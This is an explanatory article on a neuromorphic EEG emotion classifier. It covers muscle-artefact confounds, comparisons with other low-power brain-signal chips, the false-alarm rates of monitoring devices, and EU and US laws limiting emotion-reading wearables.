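The study of pleasant clips gives several reasons to think that the left-sided activity it recorded came from the brain rather than from muscles. Visible muscle artefacts were slightly more common during unpleasant clips. Constant muscle tension, which is harder to spot, would probably have affected both sides of the head and been stronger during unpleasant clips. These arguments are reasonable, but people do smile unevenly, and the study did not measure muscle activity separately.

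*Prefrontal gamma oscillations reflect ongoing pain intensity in chronic back pain patients* describes a stronger control. The researchers recorded from neck and jaw muscles as well as the scalp, and ran the same analysis on both. They also analysed the parts of the EEG that they had discarded as artefacts. If the muscle channels or the discarded signals predict the label as well as the cleaned EEG does, the result probably doesn't depend on brain activity.

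*Fear-EEG-AI*, a framework for detecting states compatible with fear, treats gamma activity as optional because headband electrodes sit over facial muscles. A designer could go further and leave out both beta and gamma. If accuracy on new clips barely fell, muscle activity would be a less likely explanation for the correct labels.

For some uses, the source of the signal may not matter. A game that adjusts its difficulty when a player looks frustrated works equally well whether its headset detects brain activity or a frown. Either way it needs no camera, though a couple of electrodes on the cheek and brow would be simpler than a full EEG cap. The source matters a great deal for someone whose face is paralysed, or for a patient who smiles to reassure a doctor. If the device reads muscles, that would also undermine any claim that it detects emotions that don't show on a person's face.

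### Separating the clip, the body and the feeling

A classifier might detect the clip, the viewer's bodily reaction or the felt emotion. These usually occur together in an ordinary test, since a funny clip makes most people both smile and feel amused, but experiments can separate them.

| Experiment | If the classifier detects the clip | If it detects facial muscles | If it detects the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
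| Test it on new clips that evoke the same emotions | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy holds up |
| Compare an amused viewer with a bored one during the same clip | Both get the same label | The label follows their expressions | The label follows their reports |
| Ask viewers to keep a straight face during a funny clip | "Positive" | "Neutral" | "Positive", if they are still amused |
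| Ask people to smile without showing them a clip | No consistent label | "Positive" | "Neutral", unless smiling cheers them up |

*Comparison Between Facilitating and Suppressing Facial Emotional Expressions Using Frontal EEG Asymmetry* uses a design like the straight-face test. Such a test needs a control for effort, because the concentration needed to hold back a laugh can itself change the EEG. For the last test, *An EEG-Based Multi-Modal Emotion Database with Both Posed and Authentic Facial Actions* (2022) describes recordings made while people copied expressions on request, felt real pain or meditated quietly. Drugs that temporarily paralyse the muscles would give the cleanest comparison, but volunteers would need help to breathe.

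Like the face, other parts of the body don't always reflect what a person feels. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, people's ratings changed with the type of clip, but their heart rhythm and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Facial muscles can also respond when a person reports no emotion.

Felt emotion is the hardest to establish because researchers have to compare the classifier's labels with what people say they feel. The most informative cases are those where a person's report matches neither the clip nor their face, such as a viewer who smiles politely through a comedy and then reports being bored. DEAP could provide some of these cases because it has ratings from all 32 participants and face videos of 22 of them. The Beijing team could use those videos to check whether DA-SNN's valence labels match the ratings or the smiles.

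## How does it compare with other neuromorphic devices that read brain signals?

DA-SNN uses very little energy per decision, but several other devices are closer to practical use. A chip from Zurich combines a spiking network with the circuits that read the electrodes, and a related system has run during brain surgery. EPFL's LogSync has tracked brain rhythms in live rats. DA-SNN has so far run on an FPGA, using other laboratories' recordings.

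### Detecting signs of epilepsy

About a third of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. Some of them can have surgery to remove the tissue where the seizures start, if doctors can find it. One clue to its location is high-frequency oscillations (HFOs), brief bursts of brain activity between 80 and 500 Hz. *An electronic neuromorphic system for real-time detection of high frequency oscillations (HFO)* (Sharifshazileh, Burelo and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip that detects them in intracranial EEG, which is recorded from electrodes inside the skull.

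The chip has eight recording channels and 1,024 analogue spiking neurons. It is made with a 180-nanometre process, much older than the 28-nanometre process used for the Zynq-7020. In each channel, an amplifier strengthens the signal and filters split it into two bands, 80–250 Hz and 250–500 Hz. Another circuit encodes changes in voltage as spikes, with "up" spikes for rises and "down" spikes for falls.

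The spikes go to 256 neurons. Up spikes raise a neuron's potential and down spikes lower it. The designers kept the weights constant instead of training them, and chose a range of response speeds that suited known HFOs. Each neuron therefore responds best to slightly different oscillations. The system reports an HFO when at least one neuron fires within a 15-millisecond window.

The chip used 614 microwatts, including its recording circuits. The circuits that receive incoming spikes used 498 microwatts, or 81% of the total, while the neurons' firing used only 0.2 nanowatts. The paper breaks the total down in two ways, one counting the amplifier and filters of a single channel and the other counting those of all eight, so the power per channel is uncertain.

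Sharifshazileh and colleagues tested the spiking network on DYNAP-SE, an earlier chip with equivalent neurons, using 18 hours of stored recordings from nine patients. They predicted that a patient would become seizure-free if the surgeon had removed all the tissue with the highest HFO rates. Their predictions were right for seven patients (78%). Six of the nine became seizure-free, so predicting that outcome for everyone would have been right for six, one fewer.

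Costa, Schaft and colleagues (2024) later reported larger tests in *Robust compression and detection of epileptiform patterns in ECoG*. Their predictions were correct for 16 of 22 patients, while always predicting success would have been correct for 14. They also sent recordings from an operating theatre in Utrecht to a DYNAP-SE chip in Zurich, which analysed them in real time.

Teurlings, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting high‐frequency oscillations in real time during epilepsy surgery with neuromorphic hardware*, tuned a simpler detector on Zurich patients and tested it on 54 patients from Utrecht. The two hospitals used different amplifiers and anaesthetics, which makes this a stricter test than tuning and testing on recordings from one hospital. The detector found high-frequency oscillations (HFOs) after surgery in ten patients, and seizures returned in nine of them. It found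 none in another 15 patients whose seizures returned, perhaps partly because the electrodes did not cover all the affected tissue. Its results correctly predicted whether seizures would return for 38 patients (70%), compared with 30 (56%) for always predicting that they would not.

The same team then used the detector during one operation. It marked HFOs within a tenth of a second and gave their final rates about a minute after each recording ended. A laptop filtered the signals and turned them into spikes for the chip, so the complete system was not low-power, though it didn't need to be because operating theatres have mains electricity.

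### The same detector on the scalp

HFOs are much harder to detect through the skull because they are weaker relative to the noise. In *Automatic Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations With Neuromorphic Spiking Neural Networks*, Burelo, Sharifshazileh and colleagues (2022) review a scalp version of the Zurich detector that ran only as a software simulation. One spiking network detects HFOs between 80 and 250 Hz, and a second detects activity between 500 and 900 Hz, above the HFO range. If both respond at the same time, the detector discards the event as an artefact.

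The test used 20 stored sleep recordings from 11 children with epilepsy. The detector classified a child's epilepsy as active if the average rate was above 0.25 HFOs per minute. This was right for 16 recordings (80%), while always answering "active" would have been right for 14 (70%). It gave no false alarms in the six recordings from seizure-free children. However, unlike a conventional detector, it found no significant difference between the affected and healthy sides of the brain.

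DA-SNN also works with scalp recordings, but its signal is easier to find in one respect, because it summarises a whole window and doesn't have to detect a faint burst that lasts a few hundredths of a second.

### From software to an analogue chip

*Neuromorphic Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Load Classification* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy a network can lose when it moves from software to analogue hardware. The study used recordings of professional air traffic controllers and novices as they watched moving aircraft on a screen for possible collisions. Each four-second trial showed either four aircraft ("easy") or eight ("hard"). The classifier received three features from a 14-electrode EEG headset and two from an eye tracker.

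| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software with precise weights | 80.6% |
| Software with weights limited to whole numbers from −3 to 3 | 76.9% |
| DYNAP-SE chip, average of five runs | 73.5% |

Always answering "hard" would be right about 53% of the time. A support vector machine, which is a conventional classifier, reached 84.3% in software. The study shows how much accuracy fell with the move to the chip, but An and colleagues report no power measurement for the chip, so the energy saving can't be calculated.

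Accuracy on new trials could be lower than 73.5%. The chip test used all 217 trials that had both EEG and eye-tracking data, including trials the team had used for training. The team also chose the network version that had done best in its software tests.

The classifier may hardly depend on brain activity either. If the chip's weights are in the order the paper lists the features, alpha power has a weight of 0, the other two EEG features have weights of size 1, and the eye-tracking features have weights of size 3 and 2. Eye movements depend on how many aircraft are on the screen. As with SEED's film clips, the label describes what people saw rather than what happened in their minds, so the network could classify correctly without measuring mental effort.

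### Why analogue circuits cost accuracy

The first loss, from 80.6% to 76.9%, came from rounding the weights. DYNAP-SE builds a weight of 3 from three parallel connections, so it can't represent a weight of 1.3. For example, training might produce weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Scaling the largest to 3 gives 3, 1.33 and 0.33. These round to 3, 1 and 0, so the third feature has no influence.

The network lost a further 3.4 points, or about seven trials, when it was moved to the chip. In a digital circuit such as DA-SNN's, a weight is a stored number, and every copy of the circuit gives the same result. In an analogue neuron, a voltage on a capacitor represents the potential, and currents through transistors set the weight and the leak. No two transistors are exactly alike, even with the same design on the same chip, and engineers call these differences mismatch.

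DYNAP-SE's neurons save power by using transistors that are barely switched on. In this state, the current depends exponentially on voltage:

$$I \propto e^{V/(nV_T)}$$

Here $V_T$ is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and $n$ is typically around 1.5. A difference of 5 millivolts between two transistors therefore changes the current by about 14%. Costa and colleagues put the typical variation across neurons with the same settings at up to 20% of the average.

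Such variation can change which neurons fire. In the earlier example of a leaky neuron, two input spikes with a weight of 0.6 raised the potential to 1.086, just above the threshold of 1. If mismatch reduced the weight by 10% to 0.54, the potential would reach only 0.977 and the neuron would not fire. If weights followed a bell curve around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 20%, about a third of such neurons would fail to fire.

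Averaging over many neurons reduces the problem. An and colleagues used 20 neurons for each of the two answers. If each neuron's error is independent and typically 20%, averaging 20 of them reduces it to about 4.5%. Averaging uses more of the chip, and it can't remove an error that affects all the neurons together, such as one caused by a change in temperature.

The Zurich epilepsy detector needs neurons with a range of response speeds, and mismatch provides that range without the chip storing a separate setting for each neuron. Burelo and colleagues say they searched for a suitable range of settings because the hardware could not reproduce exact values. A few neurons still fired continuously, so the researchers switched them off.

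An analogue device may also need individual adjustment. Costa and colleagues ran an automatic search for good settings at the start of every session. The Beijing team can copy one set of trained weights to any number of digital chips, although each chip might still need calibration for its wearer.

### An implant that measures communication between brain regions

LogSync is the closest of these devices to DA-SNN in purpose, since it identifies cognitive and emotional states, but it records from inside the brain and doesn't use a spiking network. Mahsa Shoaran, who leads the EPFL laboratory behind it, says a growing body of research links psychiatric disorders more to disrupted communication between brain regions than to a fault in any one region. LogSync therefore measures synchrony between regions as well as the strength of their rhythms.

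One common measure of synchrony is the phase locking value:

$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i(\phi_1[n]-\phi_2[n])}\right|$$

Here $\phi_1[n]$ and $\phi_2[n]$ are how far each of two regions' rhythms is through its cycle at reading $n$. If one region always lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, the value is 1. If the lag is a quarter of a cycle in half the readings and zero in the rest, the value is 0.71. If all lags are equally common, it is 0. DA-SNN's entropy features cannot capture this because they discard the timing of the waves.

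LogSync saves energy by calculating with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction. To multiply 8 by 32, for example, a circuit can add their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 5, to get 8, which is the logarithm of the product, 256.

*A 16-Channel Low-Power Neural Connectivity Extraction* (2022) describes an earlier version of the design, a 60-microwatt chip that measured synchrony and triggered stimulation in rats. *A 32-Channel 196-μW Logarithmic SoC for Brain Network Connectivity Extraction* (Alex, Yadav and Joo, 2025) describes a successor with twice as many channels. It adds a classifier for psychiatric symptoms but uses more power per channel, about 6.1 microwatts compared with 3.8.

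According to Luterbacher, the EPFL team tested LogSync on stored recordings from inside people's brains. One set captured changes in engagement during a mental task, and the other emotional arousal as people watched video clips. The algorithm distinguished the states in both, but the October 2026 announcement gives no accuracy figures. The live experiments in rats tested the chip's timing, not its ability to recognise emotions.

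Recording inside the brain reduces some of the problems DA-SNN faces. The electrodes are close to the active cells, so the signals are stronger and less mixed. Two scalp electrodes often pick up the same source, which can make two brain regions appear synchronised when only one is active. Facial muscles also affect recordings inside the brain far less, so a correct label is less likely to come from detecting a smile. But LogSync could still have recognised the video clips instead of the viewers' arousal.

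Implanted electrodes also stay in roughly the same place, whereas a headband shifts every time someone puts it on. But implanting them requires surgery, and they cover only the areas that doctors chose. Few people have them, and those who do usually have a serious illness, so a classifier trained on their recordings might not work for anyone else.

### What custom asynchronous silicon can reach

Speck, an image-processing chip, shows how little power a larger spiking network can need on custom silicon. Yao, Richter and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip*. Speck has no clock, while the Beijing accelerator has two. Each of Speck's circuit blocks starts work when data arrives and passes on its result with a handshake. The chip has 328,000 neurons and a built-in camera whose pixels send spikes only when the brightness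 changes.

Speck's processor uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest. The system used as little as 0.70 milliwatts while recognising hand gestures and ways of walking. A 100 milliamp-hour battery could power the resting processor for about 37 days, compared with about 11 hours for an FPGA that draws 33 milliwatts when idle. Even at rest, Speck's processor uses about 158 times as much energy in a second as DA-SNN needs for one inference, so a custom DA-SNN chip would also need low idle power.

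EEG is less suited to this approach than video. A camera facing a still scene produces almost no events, so Speck can stay idle, whereas DA-SNN has new features to process in every window. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary spiking networks fire at similar rates for very different inputs, so they save little energy on easy ones. Yao's team added attention modules that suppress less important activity, much as DA-SNN's gate suppresses weak features before they become spikes.

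### Why the figures don't give a ranking

The power and energy figures cover different parts of each system. The Zurich chip's 614 microwatts and LogSync's 200-microwatt limit include the circuits that record the signals, but DA-SNN's 2.66 microjoules excludes recording because its input came from stored datasets.

The comparison also depends on how often each device makes a decision. At one classification a second, the Zurich chip would use about 230 times as much power as DA-SNN's inferences. But the Zurich detector looks for oscillations in 15-millisecond windows, or about 67 a second. At that rate, DA-SNN's inferences would average 177 microwatts, and the Zurich chip would use only about 3.5 times as much. These figures exclude DA-SNN's recording circuits and idle power.

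The devices are also hard to rank by accuracy. The Zurich figure of 78% is for predictions about surgery for nine people, while DA-SNN's 96.85% is how often its classifications of short stretches of EEG matched the film labels. The table therefore includes in brackets the score from always choosing the most common answer. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Device | Signal and task | Hardware | Power or energy | Accuracy | Recordings |
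|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich detector, 2021 | Electrodes inside the brain; predict whether surgery stops seizures | Custom 180 nm chip; network tested on DYNAP-SE | 614 microwatts, including recording | 78% of 9 patients (67%) | Stored |
| Zurich detector, scalp version | Scalp EEG; identify active epilepsy | Software simulation | – | 80% of 20 recordings (70%) | Stored |
| Zurich detector, 2026 | Electrodes on the brain's surface; predict whether seizures return | DYNAP-SE and a laptop | – | 70% of 54 patients (56%) | Stored, plus one live operation |
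| Cognitive-load classifier, 2025 | Scalp EEG and eye tracking; easy or hard task | DYNAP-SE | – | 73.5% of 217 trials (53%) | Stored |
| LogSync, 2026 | Electrodes inside the brain; engagement and emotional arousal | Custom chip without a spiking network | Under 200 microwatts, including recording | None in EPFL's announcement | Stored for people, live for timing in rats |
| Speck, 2024 | Camera; gestures and ways of walking | Custom chip with no clock | 0.42 milliwatts at rest, from 0.70 running | Not a brain-signal task | Stored |
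| Beijing system, 2026 | Scalp EEG; emotion | Zynq-7020 FPGA | 2.66 microjoules per classification, without recording | Up to 96.85% on SEED (about 33%) | Stored |

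## What could emotion-reading wearables be used for, and which laws limit them?

Neuroscience News lists four uses for such wearables: continuous mental health monitoring, psychiatric diagnosis, assistive technology and adaptive neuroergonomics (adjusting work to the state of the person doing it). The reported tests of DA-SNN used film clips and music videos and did not cover any of these uses. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, and at least six US states have laws on neural data.

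### How many alarms would be right?

The state a monitoring device is meant to detect is absent most of the time. Suppose a detector looks for severe distress, which is present 2% of the time. It flags 90% of the windows in which the wearer is distressed (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These are its results over 10,000 windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
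|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not distressed | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, the share is

$$\frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-C)}$$

where $p$ is how often the state is present, $S$ is the sensitivity and $C$ is the specificity. For half the alarms to be right, this detector would need a specificity of about 98.2%. If DA-SNN's best score of 96.85% somehow held for both sensitivity and specificity on a new wearer, about 39% of its alarms would be right.

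If it classified one window a second over a 16-hour day, the detector would raise false alarms for a total of 94 minutes. A designer could require a second positive result before alerting anyone. Then 62% of confirmed alarms would be right if the two results were independent, but results from neighbouring windows aren't, because a tense jaw or loose electrode that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next.

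In a clinic where half the patients have the condition, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A study that recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people can therefore make a device look far more useful than it would be in the general population.

### What each use would need

Mental health monitoring requires tracking changes in one person over weeks or months. A developer would have to compare the device's output with symptom ratings and clinical assessments from people who take it off and refit it every day. None of DA-SNN's five datasets has more than three sessions per person. Even an accurate monitor might not help anyone, so researchers would also need a trial that sends alerts to the doctors of half the wearers and compares relapses between the two groups.

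To test the device for psychiatric diagnosis, researchers would compare its results with diagnoses from structured interviews, done by clinicians who hadn't seen those results. The patients should be people who come to a clinic with similar complaints, because telling depression from anxiety or grief is harder than telling depressed people from healthy volunteers. Frontal alpha asymmetry, an EEG measure, failed even to separate depressed people from healthy volunteers. A classifier of momentary emotion also measures the wrong thing for diagnosis, because someone with depression can laugh at a comedy and a healthy person can be sad for weeks.

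Mistakes are more acceptable in assistive technology if the user can correct them. For example, a device might alert a carer that a woman who cannot speak is upset. If she can answer yes or no with a switch, the carer can catch a wrong label by asking one question. If she cannot respond at all, she might benefit most from the device, but nobody can check whether its labels are right for her.

Neuroergonomics might mean giving an air traffic controller fewer aircraft when the workload gets too high. A system as accurate as the neuromorphic workload classifier described earlier would get about one reading in four wrong. A fair trial would compare the adaptive system with one that reduced the workload equally often but at random times, because any reduction may improve performance.

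### A headset already in use

*两位院士领衔，聚焦“一老一少” 本周末，杭州连开两场脑机论坛* (沈, 童 and colleagues, 2026) describes an EEG headband from the Hangzhou company Haoshi Tianhui (皓世天辉). The wearer closes their eyes and listens to sounds such as rain or laughter. After 90 seconds, a screen shows scores for stress, emotional fluctuation and fatigue. The device has reached leading hospitals and China's justice and education systems, and people have used it more than 100,000 times.

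That number shows demand for the device, not its accuracy. The newspaper article, which previews a forum where the company's chairman was due to speak, gives no validation results. According to 沈 and colleagues, the headband is the only brain-computer interface in China whose approved uses include providing information to support the diagnosis of psychological illness. That wording leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, who can compare the scores with an interview. In a school or a prison, someone with less training might act on the scores, and the wearer might not feel free to refuse the test.

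### DeepAxtiv, an implant for depression

Zhejiang University's DeepAxtiv has been tested on patients, but it is an implant that treats depression by stimulating the brain. *我国科研团队利用脑机接口精准治疗难治性抑郁症* (江, 2026) reports a trial in six people with treatment-resistant depression, meaning at least two antidepressants of different types had failed at full dose. The system chooses a stimulation target for each patient, measures brain signals related to their symptoms, and adjusts the stimulation in response.

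All six patients responded, and five (83%) went into remission. Improvement began within one to eight weeks. According to 江, other studies of deep brain stimulation for depression average a 54% response rate and a 41% remission rate, and the treatment generally takes one to two years to take effect.

Six patients are too few to establish how much better DeepAxtiv is. The 95% uncertainty range is 54% to 100% for response and 36% to nearly 100% for remission, so the low ends are no better than the published averages. The article mentions no control group. Some patients might have improved because they expected to, because they received more care, or because their depression eased by itself.

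A stronger trial would implant the device in every patient but switch it on for only half of them at first, without telling the patients or the people rating their symptoms whose device is on. Also comparing adaptive with fixed stimulation would show whether reading the brain signals adds any benefit. The developers plan larger studies, and the clinical trial for registering the product has not begun. Even good results for the implant would not validate a headband that only reads EEG from the scalp.

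### What on-device processing protects

A wearable that ran DA-SNN on board could delete each window of EEG after classifying it. This would protect more than the wearer's emotions, because raw EEG can also show signs of epilepsy or sleepiness, and anyone who kept the recordings could analyse them again years later with better software. At 128 readings a second from 32 electrodes, with two bytes per reading, a 16-hour day produces about 472 megabytes of raw EEG. Storing only a two-bit label for one of four emotions each second would take 14.4 kilobytes.

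But the emotion labels may be what an employer or insurer wants. A record showing that Anna was unhappy in every meeting with her manager is revealing even without the EEG. The labels are also small and easy to upload, and on-device processing doesn't prevent this. A software update could also make the same headband start sending raw EEG.

An efficient classifier such as DA-SNN would remove one of the remaining obstacles to all-day monitoring, but comfortable electrodes and low-power amplifiers would help more.

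### The EU ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's annual turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

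The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* broadly interpret the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The workplace includes job interviews, temporary sites and online meetings, and the ban protects volunteers and contractors as well as employees. A person may use an emotion-reading app to learn a language at home, but a school may not require students to use it.

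The medical exception is narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to devices with a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that a device meets EU requirements. The Commission also excludes systems for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education. An employer therefore couldn't justify a mood-monitoring headband as a way to look after staff, and a school in the EU probably couldn't use a headset like Haoshi Tianhui's to screen all its pupils for stress.

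The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not to property. An employer might be allowed to measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals if no less intrusive method would work, but could not use the results to judge that person's performance.

Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state, so a system may warn a driver who is getting sleepy. The status of mental workload is less clear. The Commission's examples of prohibited uses include measuring employees' boredom and students' attention, which suggests that some workload monitors could be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers mood detection.

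### Is EEG biometric data?

The EU rules on emotion recognition apply only to inferences from biometric data, so they do not cover inferring someone's mood from the words in an email. The Commission lists EEG as a source of biometric data, so under its guidelines a DA-SNN headband would be an emotion recognition system.

The law is less certain than that suggests. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, limits "biometric data" to data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, but under one of its recitals (explanatory notes), the term should be read in light of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the GDPR's narrower definition would exclude emotion systems that cannot identify anyone. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them.

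The GDPR can restrict emotion recognition even when the data are not biometric. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still found that the bank had broken the law. An EEG headband that inferred depression would probably face stricter rules, because the GDPR gives health data special protection.

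### EU rules for other emotion wearables

Outside work and education, the AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood. The watch is high-risk even if only its owner sees the results, so on-device processing would not exempt a headband.

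The Act exempts some systems in high-risk areas from these duties, for example those that perform only a narrow task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their health or behaviour, so an emotion wearable would be unlikely to qualify.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by more than a year. The industry group Leaseurope gives a later start date for AI embedded in regulated products, and National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

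| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as a consumer mood monitor | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI embedded in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

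Organisations that use these systems must inform the people exposed to them. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July guidelines on transparency that they must do so by the time of first exposure, although the AI Act doesn't require them to give a reason. Informing people does not make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

### US state laws on neural data

Colorado and California passed the first US neural data laws in 2024, followed by Connecticut and Montana in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, as Pluribus News reports. Delaware added another in September 2026. These laws mainly address a gap in medical privacy law, which protects EEG recorded by a hospital but usually not EEG recorded by a consumer headset.

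State laws define neural data differently, so the same headband could be covered in one state and not in another. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) notes that Colorado's definition covers only data used for identification. It might therefore not cover a headband that infers its wearer's mood without identifying them. Connecticut's definition has no such limit. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) says companies there must generally either get express consent or show that the processing is reasonably necessary.

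Montana's law covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems and requires express consent for collection, marketing and research. It excludes non-neural information derived from the physical effects of nerve activity. The law therefore might not cover a headband that worked mainly by detecting smiles, because its signals would come from muscles.

Vermont's law, *H.814* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), recognises rights to neural data privacy and freedom of thought but places no duties on companies. In February, law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed it among bills that would let individuals sue, but the version that passed contains no such right. Under the law, a state advisory council is to recommend further protections by January 2027.

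Delaware's law comes closest to covering the emotion label itself. From 1 January 2027, it will require companies to get opt-in consent before processing neural data. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) reports that the law also treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category. A series of labels used to infer depression would probably qualify as health information, while a single "happy" label might not.

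### UNESCO, Chile and China

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers products from design to disposal and emphasises human dignity and rights. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies, so a wearer couldn't use it directly to stop a company from selling their data.

Chile's constitution protects brain data. Its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes consumer EEG headsets, to delete a citizen's brain data (Fortune, 2024).

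Since 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has required separate consent for processing sensitive information, including biometric and health data. The country's 2024 ethical guidelines for brain-computer interface research call for ethics review, informed consent and privacy protection, but they are aimed at researchers and don't ban emotion recognition in schools or workplaces. Medical devices also need official registration before sale, so DeepAxtiv's developers must still complete a registration trial.

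### Should the limits be tighter?

Supporters of tighter limits argue that people have less control over their brain signals than over what they say or write. Consent also offers weak protection when the person asking for it is an employer or a teacher. This argument applies whether or not the technology works well, since a headband could lose someone a promotion by reporting an emotion they never felt, or expose a feeling they had chosen to hide.

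Protecting neural data has broad political support in the United States. California's senate passed its neural data bill 38 to 0 and its assembly passed it 76 to 0, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, which Collins (2026) presented to Vermont lawmakers. Supporters could still try to close gaps in current laws, such as Colorado's narrow definition and Vermont's lack of enforceable duties.

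Opponents of the high-risk rules object to their cost and uncertainty, and more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They had some reason to complain, since the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems were high-risk. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly attributes the postponement to companies' need for technical standards and guidance before the duties took effect. The delay also means people could use mood-monitoring wearables for another year or more before these safeguards apply.

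Strict rules could also block useful products. If a headband proved good at detecting depression, the EU ban would stop a university from using it to find students who needed help. Supporters of the ban can reply that students could still use one through a doctor, without the university seeing the result.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* raises another objection to laws that single out neural data, which is that it's hard to draw a clear boundary when almost anything could reveal mental activity. A camera, a smartwatch and an EEG headband might all infer that someone is anxious, but a narrow neural data law would cover only the headband. A definition broad enough to cover all three might also include ordinary step counts or typing speeds.

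Rules about particular uses avoid much of this problem. The EU ban applies whether a system reads Ben's face, voice or EEG, and focuses on settings where he would find it hard to refuse. But it doesn't cover emotions inferred from his written messages, which an employer could analyse without asking him to wear anything.
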